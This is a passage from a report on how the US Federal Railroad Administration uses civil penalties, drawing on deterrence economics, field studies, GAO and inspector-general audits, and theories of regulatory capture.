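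Harrington's own explanation was that regulators treat companies differently according to their records. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the idea with numbers like these:

- Compliance costs $200 per period.
- In the good group, a company has a 20 percent chance of an inspection, and the fine for a violation is $50. A company that inspectors catch also moves to the bad group.
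- In the bad group, the chance of an inspection is 50 percent and the fine is $300. A company that inspectors find complying has a 90 percent chance of returning to the good group.

A company in the bad group that considered only the current period would violate, since the expected fine is $150 and compliance costs $200. But complying can return it to the good group, where violations cost little. If each period counts for 90 percent as much as the one before it, a company in the bad group that always violates can expect to pay $1,500 over time. One that complies until it returns to the good group, and violates there, can expect to pay about $880. Leniency toward companies in the good group therefore produces compliance that the fine alone would not produce.

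The reward for complying, a return to the good group, has to come quickly. If the chance of returning after a clean inspection falls from 90 to 10 percent, complying in the bad group costs the company about $1,740 over time, and it does better to keep violating.

Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students at Purdue University play this game for money. In the version above, the students complied 11 percent of the time in the good group, where the theory predicts no compliance, and 63 percent of the time in the bad group, where it predicts full compliance. They responded to the incentives, but less sharply than the theory predicts. Field evidence is more limited. Eric Helland found that American paper mills that broke pollution rules were inspected more often for the next three to six months, as Harrington's model assumes. A study of Canadian fuel storage sites found that inspections deterred later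 violations, but only slightly.

The model also has a theoretical weakness. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result depends heavily on his assumptions that all companies are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. In practice, a regulator would have to guess which companies need the threat to comply.

Heyes and Rickman's *Regulatory dealing* (1999) offers another explanation, in which the regulator overlooks some violations in return for compliance elsewhere. Suppose that two rules each cost a company $15 to obey and that the largest possible fine for breaking either one is $10. If the regulator fines every violation, the company breaks both rules and pays $20. If the regulator offers to ignore one rule as long as the company obeys the other, the company accepts, because $15 is less than $20, and obeys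 one rule instead of none. But if each rule cost $8 to obey, the company would obey both without a deal, and the deal would halve its compliance.

A settlement conference covering hundreds of cases would be a natural place for such deals, but the public record doesn't show whether FRA makes them. They would be hard to defend if the neglected rule protected track workers and the enforced one concerned paperwork.

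Companies also have reasons to comply apart from the regulator. Some managers are honest, as Heyes notes, and a derailment costs a railroad far more than a fine. The consultants in FRA's 2009 report agreed that railroads have a strong interest in safety, but argued that competition still tempts them to take small shortcuts that add up. Fines probably matter most for rules that companies have the least reason of their own to follow, such as those on recordkeeping or on hazards that mainly threaten outsiders.

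### Inspections and fines

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's workplace safety agency had randomly chosen to inspect with 409 similar ones that it could have chosen but did not. Injury rates fell 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces, and injury costs fell 26 percent more. The study found no sign that the inspections reduced employment or sales.

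Random selection makes this strong evidence that inspections work, but not that fines do. An inspection combined a visit, a list of faults, an order to fix them and sometimes a penalty, and the study measured only their combined effect. The later study of federal OSHA inspections, which found 9 percent fewer serious injuries, has the same limit.

Extra inspections of factories in Gujarat, by contrast, barely reduced pollution, because the regulator did nothing about moderate violations. One likely reason for the difference is that injuries cost employers money, so an inspector who points out a dangerous machine is partly helping the employer, while other people bear most of the cost of pollution. A worn brake is more like the dangerous machine, so an inspector's warning may do a good deal to improve railroad safety even without a fine.

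Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied fines at American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine cut the rate of water pollution violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of this drop came from the regulator's reputation, as other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. The absolute change was small because about 98 percent of mills complied in a typical month, so a two-thirds cut in violations would be a little over one percentage point.

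If these results carried over to railroads, they would favor more, smaller fines. Neighboring companies learn from a fine that the regulator is willing to impose one, and reducing it by a quarter should hardly weaken that effect. But Treves and colleagues' study of California's $3,000 minimum penalties found little effect on most pollutants. Companies may learn something new when a regulator that seldom fines does so, while an automatic $3,000 penalty becomes a predictable expense. The California plants were also public utilities, some of which needed millions of dollars' worth of new equipment.

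Mining provides little evidence on whether penalties deter violations. In 2019 the Labor Department's inspector general published an audit of the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) titled *MSHA Did Not Evaluate Whether Civil Monetary Penalties Effectively Deterred Unsafe Mine Operations*. More than a decade after Congress had raised the penalties, the agency still could not say whether they worked. Comparing fines with accidents would not settle the question, because dangerous mines get more fines. Heavily fined mines could have more accidents even if every fine made its mine safer.

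Higher fines can also lead companies to spend more on fighting them. Heyes describes a 1989 model by John Kambhu in which a company can spend money on compliance or on lawyers. If its lawyers can get 30 percent off any fine, the company saves only 70 cents for each dollar of fine it avoids by complying. A stricter standard exposes it to a larger fine, so it spends more on lawyers, who reduce the 70 cents further. In Kambhu's model, a company that is already violating responds to a stricter standard by complying even less. Mining companies behaved somewhat like this after 2006, when higher penalties led them to contest thousands more violations.

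One advantage of FRA's nearly uniform discount is that a railroad gains little by hiring better lawyers if its penalty falls by about a quarter however well it argues.

FRA also hopes that lower penalties will encourage railroads to share information. Economists have a good argument for this, but it applies only to faults that the company reports itself. In a model that Heyes takes from Livernois and McKenna, a company whose pollution control breaks down must repair it if it reports the breakdown to the regulator. If the fine for a breakdown is too high, companies hide breakdowns and leave them unrepaired. The regulator does better with a low fine for faults a company reports and a high one for faults it conceals. FRA's 25 percent discount goes to railroads whose faults an inspector found, so it gives them little reason to report others.

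### Publicity

In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces with large penalties. Its regional offices generally issued one when the initial penalty reached a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compares workplaces neighboring those just above the cutoff with workplaces neighboring those just below it. The two groups should have been alike except for the press release.

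After OSHA issued a press release about a penalty, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. The study separates the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine unusually well because it compares penalties just below and just above the cutoff for a press release, such as $39,000 and $41,000. Its results apply to penalties near that cutoff, and a press release about a routine $5,000 penalty might have a much smaller effect.

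OSHA publicized the initial penalty before any settlement, so a later discount would not have undone the effect of the publicity. A regulator that needs to settle for a reduced penalty can still publish the original charge and describe what went wrong. FRA's annual list leaves out that description.

Johnson's evidence suggests that employers worried mostly about how their workers would react. Rail workers have strong unions, which read FRA's figures. People's World's *Two freight railroads account for half of industry safety problems* (2026) compared Union Pacific's and Norfolk Southern's fines with their revenues, and quoted union leaders who welcomed the fines but called the industry's safety culture "alarming". The article appeared in September 2026, almost a year after the end of the fiscal year it covered. Local workers could probably act more easily on a notice about a particular yard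 issued a week after the inspection.

### Escalation

The Environmental Protection Agency imposes higher fines on repeat violators of air pollution rules and can label them high-priority violators, which brings closer scrutiny. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer estimated the value of this system in *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020). They modeled how each plant decides when to invest in pollution controls, knowing that repeated violations will bring harsher treatment, and fitted the model to data on real plants.

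They then used it to simulate a regulator that ignores a plant's history. With total fines held constant, the damage from pollution rose by 164 percent. To keep the damage constant, the regulator had to raise fines by 519 percent. A regulator that can impose only limited fines therefore prevents much more damage by saving the large ones for repeat violators, much as Harrington's theory predicts. These simulated results depend on plants looking ahead and understanding how the regulator will treat them.

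This research suggests that the larger problem with FRA's discount is that it is uniform. If a railroad gets 25 percent off both its first and fifth violations of a rule, its record has no effect on the discount. FRA could collect the same total by giving a larger discount, such as 40 percent, on first violations and none on repeats. The size of the first-violation discount would depend on how common repeats are.

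Escalation is harder to sustain against companies that break rules often. Shimshack and Ward (2018) point out that a threat against an infrequent violator takes little effort to maintain because the regulator seldom has to carry it out. The regulator must fine a frequent violator repeatedly, and each fine takes staff time. Large railroads are frequent violators because of their size, so FRA would need to base escalation on a rate, such as repeated defects per thousand cars inspected, or on the record of a single yard.

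### FRA's own case for its penalties

In 2008 a Senate committee questioned whether lowering penalties in exchange for promised safety improvements was the best way to make railroads safer. Congress had the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) hire an outside consultant to examine its use of penalties. The consultant, the Ventura Group, delivered the study in July 2009, and FRA attached it to that year's enforcement report.

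After reviewing FRA lawyers' settlement notes, the consultants disputed the premise, concluding that FRA gave credit for improvements a railroad had already made or begun, not for promises of future ones. They also concluded that it was impossible to measure a particular penalty's effect on safety, and said they knew of no agency that had done so.

The accident data were one problem. Each railroad chooses the codes for the causes of its accidents, and the codes don't match FRA's rules. If a speeding train runs past a stop signal and derails, one railroad might blame the speed and another the missed signal. The codes leave out underlying causes, such as a decision to skip training. The consultants also saw no way to hold other factors constant while a penalty took effect.

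They relied on two other kinds of evidence. The first was the long fall in train accidents, to about three per million train miles, since FRA began issuing its main safety rules in the 1970s. FRA's rules may well deserve some of the credit, but Congress also freed railroads from much of their price regulation in 1980, and they went on to spend heavily on better track and equipment. The accident rate fell by about 25 percent between 1988 and 1997 and by another 12 percent over the following ten years, while inflation eroded the many listed fines that FRA had left at their 1988 amounts. This makes the trend weak evidence for fines, though it doesn't prove that they are useless.

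FRA also cited the judgment of its inspectors, who reported that railroads responded to penalties with better compliance. It repeated this argument in its fiscal 2025 report. Inspectors know a lot about how a particular railroad reacts, but they chose which faults to penalize, and they may not notice how often similar faults disappeared after a warning alone.

The study's most useful evidence concerns an audit and follow-up talks with railroads, rather than fines. Trains that carry hazardous materials must have a document showing where each dangerous car is, so that firefighters know what they are facing. An audit in 2003 found errors in this document on 7.4 percent of trains. FRA staff went over the results with the railroads during the following year, but in 2006 the rate was 13.2 percent.

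FRA then published the 2006 results, threatened railroads with compliance orders, and warned crew members that they could be personally liable. Fire chiefs pressured local rail yards, and middle managers at the railroads added the documents to their performance goals. In 2007 the rate was 5.8 percent.

Publicity combined with threats seems to have achieved a lot here, and private discussion little. The case doesn't show how much publicity and threats each contributed. FRA also had no comparison group, and some of the fall might have happened anyway after an unusually bad year. Canadian National, at 15.8 percent, and Kansas City Southern, at 10.8 percent, were still well above the other railroads.

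The consultants were right that FRA could not use its accident data to measure the effect of a single penalty. But it could measure the effect of a penalty policy on defects, which are far more common than accidents. Random assignment would address the consultants' concern about holding other factors constant. GAO had already recommended in 2007 that FRA evaluate its enforcement program.

FRA could, for example, pick 400 rail yards and write to a random half of them, warning that for one year inspectors would recommend a penalty for every repeat of certain brake and safety appliance defects. It would then compare defects per car in the two groups. Inspectors who knew which yards had received the letter might record defects differently there, so FRA would need to send inspectors who had not seen the list to do the final count. A second experiment could test the discount itself by withholding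 it from half the yards while keeping the share of defects fined the same in both groups.

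## What government audits of rail enforcement found

Without experiments of that kind, the best outside evidence on FRA's penalties comes from government auditors. GAO has audited rail enforcement for Congress since at least 1982. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) also audits FRA and the department's other agencies. Both offices can recommend changes but cannot order FRA to make them.

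### Slow penalties and uneven inspectors

In 1982, FRA relied mainly on routine inspections of particular cars and stretches of track. GAO's *Rail Safety Inspection and Enforcement* (1982), testimony that drew on a new audit, argued that these inspections corrected individual defects without improving the railroads' own safety programs. It urged FRA to do fewer of them and to review whole railroads instead, which had worked well in three trials. It also questioned whether FRA's penalties deterred violations. FRA took an average of 20 months to settle a violation.

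GAO's *Railroad Safety* (1991) used FRA's files to trace how long penalty cases took. Cases settled in fiscal 1989 had taken an average of 1,134 days, or about three years: 77 for the violation report to reach the lawyers, 422 for the lawyers to review it and send a demand, and 635 to agree on a penalty. About 24,000 violations were waiting for review or settlement. FRA gave top priority to violations that had caused, or could cause, a death, a passenger train accident or a chemical release, but even these took about 790 days.

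The auditors also chose six railroads, large and small, and looked at how inspectors had treated them from 1985 to 1989. One regional railroad with more than 500 miles of track averaged about 500 track defects a year, and had 965 in 1989. Inspectors never recommended a track penalty against it, though they did recommend penalties against other railroads for the same types of defects. Penalty recommendations also varied by region. In 1988 inspectors in one region found inadequate track inspection records 312 times and recommended no penalties, while those in another found them 433 times and recommended 165.

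On one mountain line, an inspector found 130 cracked or broken joint bars in early 1988, and a colleague found 99 in November 1989. Neither recommended a penalty. A month later, an inspector found 96 and recommended the maximum penalty for all of them, about $720,000 in total. The railroad's own inspector had marked those 96 bars for replacement three weeks earlier, and the railroad had not slowed its trains, so FRA could prove that it knew about the fault. This partly explains the change. A year after that inspection, FRA's lawyers had not yet reviewed the case.

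When negotiating settlements, FRA's lawyers generally did not look at recent inspection data, so they didn't know whether a railroad was still breaking the rule in question. In July 1988 two trains collided, killing two crew members, at a railroad that inspectors had already cited for not testing whether its employees understood the operating rules. After the accident, FRA demanded $500 for the missing tests and $750 for a missing speed limit sign. It settled both by telephone, for $500 and $250.

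GAO concluded that the program was not effective, partly because recorded defects had risen from about 290,000 in 1985 to 390,000 in 1989. The increase is weak evidence, because inspectors find more defects when they choose their sites better, and train accidents fell from 3,430 to 3,080 over the same years. Better evidence comes from one railroad, where inspectors kept finding the same locomotive faults despite more than $350,000 in penalties. In February 1990 FRA ordered 38 locomotives in one yard out of service, and the railroad revised its maintenance program the next month.

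The audit also counted defects by type, which FRA's current annual reports do not. In 1989 inspectors recommended penalties for 5.9 percent of equipment defects but only 1.3 percent of track defects. The low number of track penalties was therefore not due to a shortage of track defects, at least in that year.

GAO recommended faster demand letters and settlements, and asked FRA to consider each railroad's compliance history when negotiating. It also suggested that regional offices send the letters without legal review, since the lawyers returned fewer than 5 percent of violation reports for more evidence. The Federal Highway Administration had tried this with trucking companies and cut the process from 154 days to 86. FRA kept the legal review but set a goal of settling each case within a year after it reached the lawyers. The online entry for GAO's *Railroad Safety* (1991) lists the recommendation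 as implemented. According to the entry, FRA had eliminated the backlog, was settling cases sooner and was preparing compliance histories.

For DOT OIG's *Railroad Safety Program* (1996), auditors accompanied federal and state inspectors on 75 inspections in seven states, mostly in the West. In 74 inspections, the inspector did not look at the railroad's own inspection records. In 8 of the 26 equipment inspections, the inspector checked one side of the freight cars and let the railroad check the other. In one Oregon yard, a railroad employee finished checking a series of cars before mentioning that one of them lacked a part that stops a car from swaying and derailing. The manufacturer had released that car about two months earlier without the part on either side, and nobody had noticed.

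The auditors blamed the Federal Railroad Administration's managers for leaving inspection methods and enforcement decisions to individual inspectors. They read 75 violation reports in which the inspector had recommended a penalty for one day, and in 39 they found evidence that the violation had lasted longer. Three track faults on a California line that carried daily passenger trains went uncorrected for 22, 24 and 44 days. The inspector recommended penalties totaling $15,000, but charging for every day would have allowed $450,000. In one region, inspectors had no evidence that railroads had certified repairs for 171 of 183 violations.

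DOT OIG recommended that inspectors review records, check whole cars and confirm serious repairs, and that FRA move sooner to harsher measures when violations persisted. FRA objected that the auditors had seen only 75 of nearly 264,000 inspections, that the train accident rate had fallen 13.9 percent in two years, and that a penalty for each day requires proof for each day, including proof that trains used the track. It also argued that the audit was out of date because FRA had started the Safety Assurance and Compliance Program in 1995. In that program, teams reviewed a whole railroad with its managers and unions, much as GAO had urged in 1982, and FRA held back some penalties while the railroad cooperated. FRA still agreed to remind inspectors of most of the practices the auditors wanted.

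A random sample of 75 inspections provides about as much information about 264,000 inspections as it would about 5,000, so the complaint about the number of inspections is mostly mistaken. The main weakness is that the auditors covered only two of FRA's eight regional offices, so they could not generalize their findings to the whole country. However, the inspectors knew that auditors were watching, so ordinary inspections were probably no more thorough than the ones the auditors observed.

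### Penalties, accidents and an audit that closed early

In 2004 DOT OIG investigated an allegation that FRA's deputy administrator had tried to relax enforcement against Union Pacific. It did not substantiate the allegation. It also compared penalties with safety records at the four biggest railroads. *Safety-Related Findings and Recommendations* (Mead, 2005) reported the results to FRA's acting head. Kenneth Mead was by then the department's Inspector General and had earlier directed GAO's 1991 audit.

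Proposed and final penalties were much higher at all four railroads in fiscal 2001 to 2003 than in the three years before, but accidents per million train miles rose at three of the four. The largest increase was 7 percent, at Union Pacific, compared with 1 percent for the whole industry. Union Pacific also had the most defects per unit inspected, but FRA inspected it less often per train mile than two of the other three railroads.

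The comparison is poor evidence that fines don't work, because a worse safety record attracts more fines, as it does with mines. FRA's managers had also pushed inspectors in 2001 to cite more violations. The figures are better evidence of poor targeting, as is the record on switches that crews leave in the wrong position. These switches had caused a growing number of accidents since 1989 and had become the second most common cause of railroad accidents. FRA issued an advisory about them to all railroads after the January 2005 accident in Graniteville, South Carolina, which killed nine people.

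Mead wanted FRA to use its data to choose where to inspect, to decide when cooperation had failed and fines should begin, and to set the number and size of fines according to a railroad's history. FRA responded with a National Inspection Plan, which uses statistical models to direct inspectors to sites where problems are likely but does not address penalties.

GAO's *Rail Safety* (2007), which congressional appropriators had ordered after several serious accidents, was fairly positive about the new planning. Its main criticism was that FRA could not tell what its enforcement achieved. FRA counted inspections, penalties and accidents, but had no measure of intermediate results, such as whether railroads had fixed the problems inspectors found. FRA officials said the defect rate could not measure overall compliance because inspectors go where they expect problems and see too little of the network.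 FRA had never evaluated whether civil penalties worked, and officials said doing so would be difficult because railroads usually paid only after the yearly settlement talks.

The agency told GAO that those talks covered systemic problems as well as individual violations, but regional officials said they generally did not.

GAO counted how often FRA used each of its enforcement tools from January 2005 through July 2006. FRA assessed civil penalties for 8,606 violations. It also issued 288 special notices for repairs, 118 warning letters to individuals and one emergency order, and entered into two compliance agreements. In fiscal 2025, it issued no warning letters.

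GAO recommended that FRA measure the direct results of its inspections and penalties and evaluate its enforcement program. The department offered only technical corrections. GAO thought such measures were feasible because the federal truck safety regulator already tracked the share of companies that did better at a follow-up inspection.

On 2 April 2007, DOT OIG announced an audit that might have supplied the missing evaluation. It would determine whether FRA's civil penalty process was an effective tool for ensuring compliance. The office closed the audit on 11 September after a preliminary survey. Batts (2007) explained in *Audit Closure Notification* that it did so because FRA's lawyers were following their procedures, using other methods besides penalties, and installing a new case database. The office kept the option of auditing the database later.

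None of these reasons addresses the audit's original question of whether the penalties deterred violations, since an agency can follow its procedures perfectly and still deter nobody. After the survey found no misconduct, the office may reasonably have decided that its staff had more urgent work. But once it closed the audit, nobody outside FRA examined whether the penalties worked until Congress called for the consultants' study that appeared in 2009.

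### Penalties that ignored the facts of the case

After a runaway oil train destroyed much of the center of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013, DOT OIG reviewed how FRA enforced the rules on hazardous materials. *FRA's Oversight of Hazardous Materials Shipments Lacks Comprehensive Risk Evaluation* (2016) reports that inspectors found 33,864 infractions in fiscal 2013 and 2014 and sent 1,355 of them, or 4 percent, to FRA's lawyers. The auditors thought that the paperwork and the risk that the lawyers would decline a case discouraged inspectors from referring infractions. The lawyers also did not routinely tell inspectors how their cases ended.

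The law requires FRA to weigh the gravity of each hazardous materials violation and the company's record. To test whether it does, the auditors drew a random sample of 72 violations from fiscal 2010 to 2014. FRA had assessed penalties for 71 of them, none above the listed amount. In one case, a tank car leaked sulfuric acid and put two workers in the hospital. FRA assessed the listed $15,000, although the law allowed far more when someone was badly hurt. Two other companies each received a $5,000 penalty for offering an unsafe tank car, although one had 25 violations in the previous five years and the other had two.

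The lawyers had little reason to depart from the list. Their database filled in the listed amount, and a 2009 memo required a written explanation for anything higher. Finding no exceptions among 71 penalties suggests that fewer than about 4 percent of all penalties were above the list, though it does not rule out some.

Companies paid about $3,800 per violation, 22 percent less than FRA first demanded. The auditors also calculated that FRA had collected 5.1 percent of the $105.6 million it could have charged. That percentage is close to meaningless because it assumes a penalty of $75,000 for every violation, the maximum for a serious one.

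Most seriously, the auditors judged that 17 of the violation reports they sampled should have gone to the department's criminal investigators because of apparent false statements, repeated offenses, injuries or environmental damage. From the sample, they estimated that 227 of 1,126 reports, give or take 82, should have been referred. Neither FRA nor the investigators had any record of a referral, and some of FRA's lawyers did not know what their procedures required. A referral would only have started an investigation, so the estimate does not show how many crimes were committed.

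FRA accepted all seven recommendations. Among other things, it agreed to have its lawyers record how they weighed the legal factors in each case, to tell regional specialists what penalties resulted, and to have staff report suspected crimes directly to DOT OIG. It also said that the rate of hazardous materials releases outside train accidents, measured against the tonnage and distance shipped, had fallen almost 38 percent between fiscal 2011 and 2014.

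DOT OIG's *FRA Lacks Written Procedures and Formal Planning for Oversight* (2024) examines FRA's oversight of the limits on how long train crews, dispatchers and signal workers may work. FRA closed 2,161 violations of these rules from fiscal 2017 to 2022. It first demanded $2.31 million, reduced this to $2.04 million after dropping some charges, and settled for $1.72 million, an average of $794 per violation.

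That average includes dropped charges, which cost the railroad nothing. To exclude them, the auditors examined 481 cases with one violation and a demand of $1,000, the amount FRA normally used for these rules. Only 17 settled for the full $1,000, and 270 settled for between $800 and $899. The legal minimum in those years ranged from $853 to $976, so FRA and the railroads had little room to negotiate, and the low demand kept penalties down more than the discount did.

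For working hours, FRA's published schedule listed penalties only for breaking the recordkeeping rules. FRA's lawyers used the same $1,000 when a railroad kept someone at work too long, and an official could not explain why. By comparison, FRA listed $2,500 for failing to stop a random drug test when the employee's legal working hours ran out.

The auditors also found that FRA's annual reports for fiscal 2020 to 2022 miscounted the violations in 298 of 578 closed hours-of-service cases. The main cause was new software, which could count two employees' violations of the same rule as one. In fiscal 2022 FRA reported about 366 violations when the true number was 695. The companies had received correct demands, so the error affected only the public record.

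Inspection counts had problems too. One inspector reviewed 44 work records and entered all 44 in each of ten reports, so the database showed 440. If this is common, the database overstates the share of inspected records without defects. FRA had not cited any passenger railroad in more than ten years for breaking its rule on tiring work schedules, partly because the inspectors' software had no code for such violations.

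FRA accepted all 19 recommendations and promised to correct the violation count and clarify the penalty schedule by the end of May 2024. It defended its past penalties as lawful and noted that it had doubled the listed amounts in 2023, which raised the usual demand under these rules to $2,000. Some indirect evidence suggests that the later counts are sound. FRA's average demand per violation has risen in line with its penalty schedules, and an undercount as large as the one in 2022 would have made that average look almost twice as high.

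### What FRA fixed and what came back

FRA fixed the long delays, at least for most cases. It now uses data to direct inspectors and has given them the reports on inspections in other regions that the 2016 auditors found they lacked.

Compliance history is the clearest example of a recurring problem. In 1991 GAO asked FRA to consider companies' compliance histories in settlements, and it later closed the recommendation because FRA was preparing the histories. Mead asked for much the same thing in 2005. In 2016 the auditors found that a company with 25 past violations and one with two had paid the same penalty, so the histories were evidently not always being used.

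Auditors also repeatedly found uneven discretion. In 1991 they found that it varied among regions and inspectors, and in 1996 and 2005 that it was left to individual inspectors. In 2024 they found that a single specialist decided which hours-of-service complaints to investigate, with no detailed written procedure. Having one person decide makes for consistent decisions, but nobody could check them or easily take over the job.

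The share of defects that lead to a recommended penalty has changed little. It was 2.9 percent in 1985, 4.5 percent in 1989, about 3 percent in 2005 and 2.5 percent in fiscal 2025. None of the auditors worked out what the share should be, so they could not say whether this was a failure.

Problems may return partly because of how auditors close recommendations. FRA usually responds with a new instruction, manual or database field, and an auditor can confirm that it exists long before anyone knows whether inspectors and lawyers behave differently.

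Most of these audits also tested procedure, checking whether inspectors read records, whether lawyers explained penalties and whether database counts were correct. Even if FRA carried out all 19 of the 2024 recommendations, train crews might be just as tired as before. Mead's memo compared penalties with accidents but could not separate cause from effect. FRA has a legal duty to analyze how enforcement affects safety. For that analysis, it reused excerpts from the 2009 consultants' study in every annual report from fiscal 2009 to fiscal 2022.

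A new audit seems unlikely to settle the matter soon. DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists 22 audit reports from October 2025 to March 2026, none devoted to FRA.

### An auditor's checklist

An auditor of any safety regulator can start with a few figures and use them to choose which files to read. For FRA, the most useful would be:

1. the share of defects that lead to a recommended penalty, rule by rule, for each inspector, office and company
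2. the share of defects that reappear at the same place within a year, with and without a penalty the first time
3. the settlement as a percentage of the provable amount in every single case, since an average hides a uniform discount
4. the median number of days at each stage, from inspection to payment
5. the number of violations in a sample of paper files, compared with the number in the database

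The auditor should sample decisions that nobody normally reviews, mainly repeat defects that inspectors left as warnings and charges that lawyers dropped after the demand letter. The auditor should also read a random set of settled cases and every case in which someone was hurt. If 20 out of 100 randomly chosen files have a problem, the true share is probably between 12 and 28 percent. Reading 400 files would narrow that to 16 to 24 percent, which is seldom worth four times the work.

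| Warning sign | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Two offices penalize the same defect at very different rates | Unequal treatment, if their sites and traffic are similar | Which office is right |
| A company has many defects and no penalties | Which files to read first | Favoritism, since the defects may be minor or quickly repaired |
| Defects reappear after the company reported a repair | The repair or the follow-up failed | That a fine would have worked better |
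| Unrelated cases settle at the same percentage | The facts of each case did not set the discount | That the total was too low |
| No penalty is ever above the listed amount | Lawyers may not be adjusting for gravity or past violations | That any particular penalty was too low |
| Penalties and accidents rise together | The regulator may be reacting to a worsening record | Whether the penalties helped |
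| The regulator never cites a certain rule | Inspectors may be ignoring it, or may have no way to record it | That companies comply |

Interviews are worth the time because they can explain figures that the case files don't. The files did not show, for example, that inspectors never heard how their cases ended. Auditors should interview inspectors without their managers present, then ask the managers about the same decisions.

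An auditor could get closer to measuring safety results by inspecting 200 randomly chosen reported repairs without warning the railroad. The share of repairs that had actually been made and were still sound would be the direct measure of results that GAO asked for in 2007, and FRA would find it hard to raise that share by rewriting a manual.

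## Telling regulatory capture from reasonable leniency

Auditors found a good deal of leniency at the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), but they rarely asked whose interests it served. A regulator that accepts three quarters of a fine may be short of lawyers or unsure of its evidence. Or it may be captured, meaning it has come to serve the railroads at the public's expense. Critics often allege capture on evidence that a shortage of lawyers would explain just as well.

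### A test for capture

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated American railroads. Olney thought the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision of the railroads but barely supervised them. He also expected it to side with the railroads more as it aged.

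The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which operates mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry might want subsidies, barriers to new competitors, limits on rival products or control of prices. It often succeeds because each company has a lot at stake, while each voter loses too little to make learning about the issue worthwhile.

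Stigler tested his theory of regulatory capture on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were stricter in states with short rail hauls, where trucks competed most with railroads. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that states with long rail hauls may have been less densely populated, so heavy trucks endangered fewer people there. Stigler's data could not separate this safety explanation from railroad influence.

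Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. They define capture as regulation that the industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs away from the public interest and toward its own. Someone who alleges it should show three things:

1. a public interest, stated precisely enough that others could prove the statement wrong
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's
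3. deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift

Showing that a company benefited isn't enough to establish capture, since officials can help a company by mistake or while serving everyone. Showing motive isn't enough either, because almost every company would like lower fines. Olney's letter is also insufficient because it shows what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected of the commission, not what the commission went on to do.

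Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real capture, since companies seldom leave written proof of their intentions. That seems acceptable when the conclusion might be to abolish an agency, but the standard would be too strict as a condition for opening an investigation.

Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were replaced or scrapped. Stigler mostly had in mind rules that keep competitors out. In safety enforcement, the more likely problem is what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which companies get weaker rules and fewer penalties.

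Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests defining the public interest by the statutes Congress has passed. This works fairly well for railroad fines, because the law requires FRA to consider the seriousness of a violation and the company's record. The statute also provides a fixed standard for judging whether enforcement has shifted away from the public interest, which steady penalty figures alone can't show. The largest railroads paid almost the same share of their provable penalties in fiscal 2019 and 2025, but the share would be just as steady if the agency had always been too lenient.

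### How an industry gains influence

The best-known route to capture is the revolving door, the movement of staff between an agency and the companies it regulates. An inspector who hopes for a railroad job may go easy on railroads without anyone proposing a deal. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains that both sides can learn what to expect from past behavior and industry customs. Rules against bribery do little to prevent this, because there is no agreement for investigators to find.

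Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, used data on Australian nursing home inspectors to test whether career ties to the industry soften enforcement. They found three distinct attitudes that people tend to lump together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathizing with the problems homes face in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. For the other two attitudes, hopes of a future job in the industry mattered more than past jobs.

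However, neither the attitudes nor the career ties explained much about how strictly the inspectors enforced the rules. This weakens the case for judging an agency by its employees' résumés. But a comparison among inspectors cannot detect an influence that softens all of them equally, such as lenient instructions from headquarters.

Makkai and Braithwaite also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. Suppose an agency hires equal numbers of tough and soft inspectors, and each year 15 percent of the tough ones and 10 percent of the soft ones leave. Tough inspectors will eventually make up 40 percent of the staff, even if nobody's attitude changes. Exit interviews might help an agency worried about capture more than a ban on hiring from the industry would. Makkai and Braithwaite opposed restrictions on moving between agency and industry because they thought capture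 depended more on the situation than on a person's career. A ban would also make it harder for FRA to hire people who know track.

Officials can also come to think like the companies they regulate, especially if they learn about the field from those companies. AI regulators face this risk too. Carpenter and Moss call this cultural capture, but they count it as capture only if the companies deliberately shape the officials' thinking for their own benefit.

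An agency that depends on company data can be lenient without knowing it. FRA can inspect only a tiny fraction of the railroads' equipment and relies on the railroads' own reports for many repairs. A company that hides faults can therefore get lenient treatment without influencing anyone at the agency.

Capture is hardest to identify when it works through budgets and political pressure. Companies can lobby legislators to cut an agency's staff, or threaten officials with lawsuits and political trouble. But elected politicians are entitled to spend less on inspectors or favor lighter regulation, and may do so without prompting from the industry.

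### The safety recommendations that FRA did not adopt

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates major accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025), reporters at the University of Maryland's Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, found that FRA had fully implemented five of the 81 recommendations the board made to it from 2015 through 2024. That was the lowest rate of any regulator in the Department of Transportation.

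FRA said it had 102 open recommendations, some from 1998, and was acting or planning to act on more than 70 percent of them. It planned no immediate action on the rest, generally because it considered them infeasible or thought existing rules could deal with the problem. It did not respond when the reporters asked what actions it was taking.

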